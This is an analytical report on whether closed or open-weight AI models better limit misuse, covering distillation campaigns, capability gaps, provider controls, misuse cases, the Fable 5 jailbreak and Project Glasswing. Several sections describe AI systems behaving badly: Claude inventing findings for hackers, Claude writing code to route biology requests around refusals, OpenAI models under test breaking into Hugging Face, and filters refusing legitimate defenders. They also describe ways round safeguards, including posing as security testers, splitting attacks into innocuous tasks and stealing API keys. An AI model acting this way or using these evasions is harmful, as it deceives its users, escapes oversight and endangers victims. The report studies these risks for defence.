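DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation from OpenAI. In material published with its September 2025 *Nature* article, it denied deliberately training its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, but said that the web pages it had collected contained some of them.

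Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and in some cases from what other companies had seen on their own platforms. In Moonshot's case, details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the identifications. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it cited the campaigns to argue for stricter controls on chip exports. But other companies have made similar accusations. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions, and that Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models. Large-scale distillation probably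 took place, though each company's share is less certain.

Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's writing. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics without a licence, and Anthropic says the copying is fair use. The accusation affects who deserves sympathy, but not whether a company that sells its model's answers can keep rivals from learning from them.

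### What distillation cannot transfer

Distillation does not give the student's developer the teacher's weights, so the developer cannot examine or alter the teacher. It also does not reveal how the teacher was trained. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, and many providers hide the full reasoning behind an answer. Anthropic said Moonshot had tried to reconstruct this reasoning. Skills that nobody asks about, or that the provider's filters block, are also much harder to copy.

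Training on another model's answers cannot replace the rest of a model's training either. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the alleged Alibaba campaign yielded 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), the total would be about 29 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, roughly 500 times as many. A developer therefore needs a capable model of its own before another model's answers can improve it much. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a given campaign adds, and that the benefit probably varies with the skill in question and the developer's ability to use the data.

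The teacher's safeguards may not transfer to the student. The student can learn some refusals if the teacher's answers include them, but the provider's filters, monitoring and account bans don't carry over. Anthropic warned that capabilities copied this way could spread without safeguards, especially if the developer published the student's weights.

Distillation also takes time. A rival can start only once it has access to the teacher, and must then collect answers, train the student and test it. A company could keep rivals from starting by not selling its best model, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos Preview, but it would give up the revenue. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) dates the campaign to a period when only selected defenders could use Mythos Preview. If the fake accounts had access only to the Claude models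 on general sale, they could have helped Alibaba catch up with Mythos Preview only indirectly.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open-weight models in months. They take an open-weight model's test score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. The result depends heavily on which tests they use.

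*How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2024, found that the best open models matched the scores of closed ones 5 to 22 months later, depending on the test. In October 2025 Epoch AI combined many tests into a single index and put the average gap at about three months. The change of method may explain as much of the drop as progress by open developers does. Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones at about seven months since 2023. This gap is related to the one between open and closed models, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but it is not the same. The other estimates in the table come from the UK AI Security Institute, the blogger Scott Alexander and the release dates of two models skilled at cyberattacks.

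| Date of estimate | Source | What it compares | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models | Separate tests | 5 to 22 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models | Index combining many tests | About 3 months on average |
| 2026 | Just Security | Chinese and American models | Not stated; average since 2023 | About 7 months |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Best open and closed models | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
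| August 2026 | Alexander | Best open and closed models | Personal judgement | About 6 months |
| September 2026 | Release dates | Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 | Time between two models with strong cyber skills | About 5 months |

These figures may understate or overstate the gap. A developer can prepare its model for well-known tests, so a good score may overstate how useful the model is in practice and make the gap look shorter than it is. The count also starts when a closed model is released, so it leaves out any months in which the company was already using the model internally. But an open developer may hold back a finished model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 for safety testing, so its abilities may be closer to the frontier than its release dates suggest.

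Six months is a reasonable working estimate of a company's lead in 2026, at least for cyberattacks. The estimates do not show how much of the catching up is due to distillation, published research or undetected theft. Perfect security would prevent only the theft, so it might extend the company's lead very little.

### What a lead of six months can buy

Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and an open-weight model with the same skill will appear six months later. Suppose also that defenders who have the closed model can repair 30 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. If they start immediately, the number left when the open model appears is

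1,000 × 0.7^6 ≈ 118

If the developer keeps the model to itself, or defenders ignore it, the lead delays the danger without reducing it. All 1,000 flaws will still be there when attackers download the open model. Defenders can start repairs that day, but they will need another six months to get down to 118, and attackers will have the same tool throughout.

Slow repairs waste most of a lead even when defenders have access to the model. The open-source projects that received Anthropic's reports in the spring of 2026 had patched about 6 per cent of the flaws by June, or roughly 3 per cent a month. At that rate, about 830 of every 1,000 flaws would remain after six months. The true rate may have been higher, because Anthropic had sent some of the reports only recently. But at a similar pace, hiring people to write and install patches would do more good than guarding the weights for another month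 or two.

The same lead buys less against a biological weapon, because Amodei himself expects that preparing a defence would take years.

If a spy agency copies the closed model after two months and defenders have not used it to repair any flaws, the agency has all 1,000 flaws to itself for the next four months, while everyone else believes the model is still secret. If defenders have been repairing 30 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, the agency finds only 490, and the number keeps falling while it plans its attacks.

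## Does controlling access reduce misuse or move it?

Controlling access both reduces misuse and moves it. Providers of closed models have blocked some misuse completely and interrupted more of it, though often only after attackers had robbed their first victims. Some of the users they banned came back within days under new names, and others moved to models with weaker controls. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger, because people who misuse a downloaded model leave few records.

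### Six controls, and what is left of them after release

The provider of a closed model can act against misuse at several stages, from when a customer signs up to when the provider contacts the authorities. Nearly all of these powers depend on the model running on the provider's own computers.

| Control | What the provider of a closed model does | What happens on a private copy of released weights |
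|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Turns away some countries and makes suspicious customers prove who they are | Nobody checks |
| Refusals | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | They stay in the weights until someone removes them |
| Filters | Runs separate programs that stop dangerous requests and answers | The user can leave them out |
| Monitoring | Keeps records and looks for patterns across conversations and accounts | The developer sees nothing |
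| Bans | Closes accounts | There is no account to close |
| Reports | Warns victims, other companies and the authorities | The developer has nothing to report |

A company that hosts an open-weight model can apply all six controls to its paying customers, but anyone who wants to avoid the controls can run a private copy or find a less careful host.

A filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers as they pass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. The provider can change what a filter blocks after launch, as Anthropic did when it retrained Fable 5's biology filter to let more harmless research through.

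Filters, account bans and identity checks work better together than alone. Suppose a filter stops 90 per cent of attempts to get one dangerous answer, and each attempt is independent. A user who can try 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting the answer. If the provider closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 27 per cent. But a user who can open eight accounts has 24 attempts and a 92 per cent chance, so bans achieve little unless the provider also checks who is opening accounts.

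### Intrusions, and how late the bans came

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. It blamed a group working for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

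The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value to a spy. Claude also exaggerated and sometimes invented its findings, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its claims. These errors will probably become less of an obstacle as models improve.

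Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was so persistent. Over the next ten days, the company closed the hackers' accounts as it found them and warned victims and the authorities. The bans cut the hackers off from Claude, and the warnings gave victims a chance to remove them from their systems. But Anthropic found signs that the group had already passed its access to those systems to other teams, who could keep using it without Claude. The company did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly it reacted.

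A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a much wider range of attackers, whom the company had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no intrusions that used Fable or Mythos, its most capable models.

One of the operations was Russian espionage, which Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, the group that had read Microsoft executives' email two years earlier. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Before Anthropic intervened, the spies had stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency and the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. They had also set AI agents to watch for security products that detected their malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware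 until the product no longer detected it. A ban cuts such agents off from their model, but the spies keep the stolen data and the malware they have already built.

Criminals often worked too fast for a ban to protect the first victim. Anthropic suspected several of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. At one software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. At another, they stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

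Attackers also hid behind other people's accounts. A customer's software connects to the model using a secret code called an API key, and anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense. The suspected ShinyHunters members used one victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, mixing requests with those of the real owners. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, including political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and built a dark web search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters by name.

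In propaganda cases, bans came earlier relative to the harm. An operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic closed the account before the sites attracted many real readers. Propagandists need time to build an audience, so a provider has longer to notice them than to notice a thief, who may need only an afternoon.

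All these accounts come from Anthropic, whose safeguards are in question. The company chose which cases to publish and cannot count the ones it missed. But it described many successful thefts at length, which a company trying only to advertise its safeguards would be unlikely to do, so its account of the damage is fairly credible. Its claim that Fable and Mythos were free of such attacks is harder to assess, because both models were new and few people had access to Mythos.

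### Biology, where the suspects were scientists

Anthropic published five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It believes it was the first company to publish such cases. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Research that makes a virus more dangerous can also help to make a vaccine, so it is seldom possible to tell a person's purpose from their request.

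In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus at a military institute, in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company does not sell it. The platform sent its traffic through American computers and used a service that kept no records of conversations. When it expected Claude to refuse a request, it sent the request to a competitor's model.

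Anthropic closed the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then rewrote the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described the task as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its results. The ban interrupted the work only briefly, although the filter had blocked the original application.

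The filters had a clearer effect on a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Over several weeks, this person exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning experiments and analysing data. Because the filters on stronger models block such work, all the conversations took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. The company judged that these models had provided mostly clerical help. Even if it was wrong, the filters had kept its best models out of the project.

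In another case, a user reached Claude through a reseller with more than a dozen customers and had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on viruses in the smallpox family in about an hour. The filter let it through because the applicant proposed to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned toxins, and the filter let most of the work pass, as Anthropic had intended. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, whereas these researchers were designing new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic eventually closed their accounts under a separate rule, because they were connecting from countries it does not serve.

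Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its models' strongest biological capabilities only to users it had vetted. That conclusion suits a company that sells closed models, but it follows from the evidence. A vaccine researcher and a weapons scientist can send the same request, so a provider has to know who they are to treat them differently.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using either model. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive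 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the next day that the company had switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider can withdraw a closed model within hours, but Anthropic could not limit the withdrawal to the people the order covered, because its account checks did not record nationality.

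The government had learned that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Testers from Anthropic, two governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, but the safeguards had still failed in at least this small way.

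Anthropic argued that the failure hardly mattered. When it repeated the tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere almost everything the order removed, and no order could have recalled the downloaded copies of Kimi. But the company had a strong interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Officials may have worried less about these flaws than about what the next jailbreak would make available.

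On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests. Every user received it at once, whether they wanted it or not, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot arrange.

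The government lifted the restrictions in exchange for closer supervision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity and to work with it on future releases, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

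### Known misuse of open-weight models

The best-documented attack with an open-weight model came to light because the attacker's autonomous hacking agent accidentally exposed its own records. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 that the agent had started a file server in its home directory, which let anyone read them. The attacker had built the agent from freely available parts. A DeepSeek model did the reasoning, and Hermes Agent, a program with no safety layer of its own, let the model operate a computer.

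IT Brew reported that the attacker tried to break into more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly through the agent. When an attempt failed, the agent could look up other known flaws and try those. Unit 42 could confirm only three break-ins. The low success rate suggests that the agent was not very good, though a human hacker could hardly have tried so many targets with so little effort.

Much of the other evidence concerns what criminals could do rather than what they have done. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days examining open-weight models that people had left accessible on the internet. Dawan Africa (2026) reports that many had few or no safeguards, so strangers could use them to write scam messages or spam. Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that when Meta was asked what developers should do about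 such abuse, it declined to discuss responsibility and pointed to its protective tools and its guide to responsible use. The tools and the guide help only if users choose to adopt them.

Criminals also sell access to models without safeguards. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* found subscriptions priced from $6 to $990 a month. About 70 per cent of these products were open-source models fine-tuned to produce malicious material, and the rest were public models with prompts for getting round their restrictions. The company tested the most popular ones and found that none could produce a working attack tool. The best scripts had a sound design but broken parts. They could save an experienced criminal some time but not replace experience. These results apply to the models on sale at the time of the tests, and the models that criminals can adapt have been improving quickly.

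### Safeguards that survive modification

Open release would be much less risky if users could not remove a model's safeguards. Researchers have measured how dangerous a model becomes after someone removes them, and have tried to build models that never learn the dangerous material.

OpenAI measured the risks of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on contests in which players break into practice systems. They then compared its results with those of other models.

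Even the altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High" risk in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, the altered gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well.

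This is a demanding test, because few attackers could match OpenAI's engineers or equipment. But it measures the model's capability rather than the strength of its safeguards, which OpenAI assumed someone would remove. OpenAI released the model because the result seemed tolerable. A developer of a much stronger model could run the same test and get a result that rules out release.

In *Deep Ignorance*, which Casper called a proof of concept, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model ignorant of biological threats by filtering its training data. They compiled a list of terms that often appear in texts about such threats, and a program searched the data for documents containing at least two of them. In one version they deleted all of these documents, about 8 per cent of the total. In another, a second program checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and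 put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered and unfiltered data. To measure dangerous knowledge without spreading it, they used multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the removed material, while earlier safeguards had lasted a few hundred steps at most.

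The resistance is impressive but not permanent. The models had trained on 550 billion tokens, more than 1,800 times as much text as the attack used, so a rich attacker could train them on much more text and still spend far less than a new model would cost. The attacker would also need the missing texts, which a novice may not be able to find or recognise. Filtering therefore probably works best against novices, the people who worry Amodei most.

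O'Brien and colleagues also found an easier way round filtering. A filtered model can still use dangerous facts it has not memorised if someone supplies them in a prompt or connects the model to a search engine. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful subjects, helped prevent this. But no combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

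In September 2026, Anthropic described its research on distillation, which found that a student model could gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the answers it learned from contained little about either subject, because general reasoning skill carries over. If so, removing a body of knowledge from a very capable model still leaves it good at reasoning.

### Why the records cannot rank the two kinds of model

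Published cases of misuse involve closed models far more often than open ones. Anthropic alone closed 832 accounts for hacking or related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It has this figure because it can monitor its customers, and nobody could produce a comparable one for Llama or DeepSeek.

The number of recorded cases is the true number multiplied by the share that somebody detects:

records = misuses × detection rate

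Suppose people misuse closed models 1,000 times in a year and providers detect half of these cases, producing 500 records. Suppose they also misuse open-weight models 500 times and investigators detect 2 per cent, producing 10 records. The ratio of recorded cases is 50 to 1, but the true ratio is 2 to 1. If investigators detected only 0.5 per cent of the misuse of open models, the same 10 records would mean 2,000 cases, twice as many as for closed models. Since nobody knows the detection rates, we can't tell from the records which kind of model people misuse more.

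Providers' counts of detected misuse are also a poor guide to changes over time. A provider that detects 30 per cent of 1,000 cases records 300. If misuse falls to 800 cases and the detection rate doubles to 60 per cent, the provider records 480, and its safeguards appear to be getting worse.

The cases also differ in kind, because a provider's figures can include people the model refused to help, while misuse of an open model usually becomes known only through a victim or a blunder like the exposed file server. Accounts are a poor unit for counting too, since some operations use thousands and others use one. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a growing "visibility gap" as criminals run models on their own machines. Flashpoint sells intelligence about such threats, but its point holds because developers can't monitor models running on other people's machines.

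Investigators could instead start from the victims and ask which model each attacker used, but a stolen database seldom contains that information. Where outsiders have obtained attackers' own records, the evidence is mixed. Lawfare cites a report by OALABS Research on a single hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The DeepSeek agent had three confirmed victims. Two cases are too few to rank open and closed models, but they show that closed models have helped people do serious damage.

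### Where blocked users go

A few attackers have left evidence of how they reacted to controls. The person behind the DeepSeek agent had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some requests and that it had eventually disabled a linked account. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, Unit 42 thought such controls had "likely" limited the Western models' usefulness and led the attacker to choose DeepSeek. IT Brew reports that the attacker still used Claude Code for minor tasks such as testing connections.

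This is the clearest case of an attacker moving from closed models to an open-weight one, but the motive is an inference. The attacker might have preferred DeepSeek anyway because it was cheap. DeepSeek also offers its models through its own service, so the attacker may have been drawn by a more permissive provider rather than by open weights.

Anthropic's cases show several other reactions. The chikungunya platform switched to more permissive models. The bird flu researcher stayed with Claude but used weaker versions. In northern Yemen, a group was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. By the time Anthropic closed its accounts, the group had already built simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude. A Chinese military researcher ran a private model alongside Claude while designing software to plan attacks on air defences.

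Many attackers have gone to great trouble to keep using closed models. They stole API keys, used resellers and opened accounts under false identities. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed every time. Other criminals advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave customers a different model, and stole their login details. People evidently went to this trouble because, in the first half of 2026, the best closed models still offered them more ability or convenience than free downloads did.

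The size of that advantage determines how much controlled access achieves. Suppose controls stop a share *b* of harmful projects, a share *m* of the people they stop move to an open-weight model, and those people do a fraction *r* of the harm they would have done with the closed one. The harm that remains, as a share of the original, is

(1 − *b*) + *b* × *m* × *r*

If controls on a closed model stop 80 per cent of harmful projects, but three-quarters of the people behind those projects move to an open model that is half as useful to them, half the harm remains. If the open model becomes 90 per cent as useful, 74 per cent remains. The reduction in harm falls from 50 per cent to 26 per cent, even though the provider's controls are just as strict and its published figures might look the same. Open-weight models are about six months behind closed ones, so strict controls on a closed model lose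 much of their value within a year unless defenders have used the time to prepare.

When access controls drive users to a private model, the provider can no longer see what they are doing or warn their victims, a drawback the formula leaves out.

### Novices, criminals and states

Controlled access should hinder novices most, because they are least able to alter a model, run it well or recognise a wrong answer. BI.ZONE's tests suggest that the uncensored models on sale could not make up for novices' lack of skill. Lawfare likewise judged, before GLM-5.3 appeared, that open-weight models sped up experts' work but could not run a whole campaign on request. But lack of skill is becoming less of a barrier. The DeepSeek agent could already pursue hundreds of targets, although it did so badly, and novices could use such a tool once someone published an easy version.

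There is less evidence in biology, where novices matter most. None of Anthropic's five cases involved a novice. The filters may have discouraged novices, few may have tried, or some may have escaped notice. Filters on closed models can delay a novice who wants a known weapon only while no open-weight model helps equally well, so the tests before each open release matter a great deal.

Criminals treat access controls as a business expense. They can buy or steal another account after a ban, and the ShinyHunters cases show how much they can take before one. Bans still waste their time and money, and a provider that learns their methods can make the next attack harder. As open-weight models improve, more criminals will probably find it cheaper to run one than to keep replacing accounts.

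States have the most ways to get around access controls. They can pay resellers, work through universities and front companies, and run large models in their own data centres. The Chinese campaign of 2025 and the Russian one of 2026 both achieved a great deal before Anthropic intervened, and neither government needed Claude to keep spying.

Yet states give up some secrecy when they use a foreign company's model. Anthropic learned about a rocket programme in Yemen, Russian interest in drone parts and virus research at a military institute because the people involved had described their work to Claude. It passed much of this information to governments. A closed service may therefore be more useful for finding out what states are doing than for stopping them. That advantage lasts only as long as their engineers and scientists prefer the service to a model they can run privately.

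## Does secrecy help or hinder defenders?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff first tried using commercial models to find out what the intruder had done, but those models refused to help. The staff finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines.

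### Why the filters stopped the investigators

The intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents read the whole log, put the events in order, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days. But the agents had to read the intruder's commands and malicious code, and the commercial providers' filters blocked requests that contained them.

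A filter judges a request by its text, and an investigator can send the same text as an attacker. Both might paste a piece of malicious code and ask what it does, the investigator to learn what it damaged and the attacker to improve it. The investigator can explain the purpose, but a criminal can write the same explanation, as the Chinese hackers did in 2025 when they told Claude they worked for security firms. A provider that blocks these requests to stop criminals will therefore turn away defenders too. If 95 of every 100 people who send such code are defenders, a filter that blocks it all refuses 19 defenders for each attacker it stops.

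Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the logs, and the credentials in them, inside the company. The staff did not yet know that OpenAI's models had attacked them, and if OpenAI's service had accepted the logs, they would have sent the evidence to the company responsible.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. This advice suits the company's business of sharing open models, but Hugging Face also said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Attackers can also run models themselves, because Hugging Face hosts thousands without safeguards. ThreatDown, a security software vendor, counted 22 million downloads of these models in 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026).

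### Does trusted access solve the problem?

OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. It said it had added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models' security capabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI in the same announcement but said AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

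Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SecureWorld that no leading provider offered investigators a verified way round the filters. OpenAI and Anthropic did already have programmes for vetted defenders. PromptArmor, another security company, doubted that these programmes would have met Hugging Face's need, because they often cover only some of a provider's models.

Anthropic narrowed the gap in October. Its models on general sale "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and the expanded programme lifts some of those blocks at three levels. The lowest, Defense Access, covers investigating break-ins and analysing malicious code. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems or a client's. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight systems.

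Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the access levels with ten simulated attacks, which Claude Opus 5.5 tried five times each. With an ordinary account, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded. Anthropic presumably wanted Defense Access to block most of these attacks. The figures don't measure how many genuine investigations would get through, which is what Hugging Face needed to know.

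Vetting addresses the basic difficulty because the provider judges the person instead of the request. But it takes time. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, while Hugging Face's intruder moved through several groups of machines in one weekend. A company that has never had a serious break-in may not think to apply in advance. Anthropic also generally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse, and the log of a break-in may contain many passwords. Anthropic planned to let eligible companies store that data in cloud systems the companies control.

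A vetted defender still depends on the provider, which may lose permission to offer the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A sensible security team would probably want a stronger closed model for most of its work and an adequate open-weight one in reserve.

### Giving Mythos to defenders first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its plan to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). About 50 organisations took part in total. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026), published the same day, the independent programmer Willison agreed with restricting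 access to the model. In September, OpenAI also limited the strongest hacking skills of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The partners found many flaws, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

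Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. People checked 1,752 of those rated serious and found that 1,587 (91%) were real, but only 1,094 (62%) were serious. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Later counts suggest that repairs never caught up with discoveries. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that by October, Glasswing's partners and Anthropic had found about 135,000 flaws and released just over 9,300 patches. Those totals draw on reports from only 33 organisations. In November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public register of flaws in open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's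 Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 5,276 flaws remained after he removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, and that the register listed 217 as fixed.

| Date | What the count covers | Flaws | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 (Anthropic) | Serious flaws reported to open-source projects | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| October 2026 (Punto Informatico) | Flaws found by 33 organisations and by Anthropic | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 patches | About 7% |
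| November 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine) | Valid entries in the public register | 5,276 | 217 | 4% |

The three rows count different things, so the falling percentages do not prove that repairs slowed. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, and one patch can repair several flaws. But in the two months before Garrity's November count, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the register and recorded only 15 more fixes.

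Some of the reports were also poor. Daniel Stenberg of the curl project had examined 34 of the 45 he received and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic had begun sending unchecked findings to maintainers who asked for everything, and offering a free scanner whose results maintainers sort themselves. This gets reports to maintainers sooner but leaves these volunteers with more of the checking.

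Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts 442 published vulnerabilities attributable to Anthropic, about half a per cent of the year's total, and reports that attackers had exploited only two. The small number exploited is weaker evidence against Glasswing than Garrity implies, because a programme that finds flaws before attackers do should produce that result. The shortage of fixes is a better criticism, and Anthropic largely accepts it. When it launched further help for defenders on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

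### Who was left out, and who got in anyway

The first group of partners included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic added about 150 more in June, many from those industries, choosing organisations whose software very large numbers of people rely on. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. The roughly 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of those.

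That fraction understates the programme's reach, because a patch from Apple protects everyone who installs it. Outsiders gained much less protection for software they had written themselves. A hospital that wrote its own booking system could not use Mythos Preview to check it for vulnerabilities, and would be no better prepared when attackers obtained a similar model. In June Anthropic expected other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than four months later.

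The October programme admits many more people, including open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws, though individuals still cannot get Red Team Access. Anthropic and the American government jointly vet each applicant for the highest level, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. A foreign electricity company that wants this level therefore needs approval from American officials, who may have their own reasons to refuse.

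Anthropic also failed to restrict the first version to the people it had chosen. A handful of people in a private chat on the messaging service Discord gained access on launch day, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. The group collected information about unreleased models and apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models, according to The Next Web. The group was still using the model two weeks later, when it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

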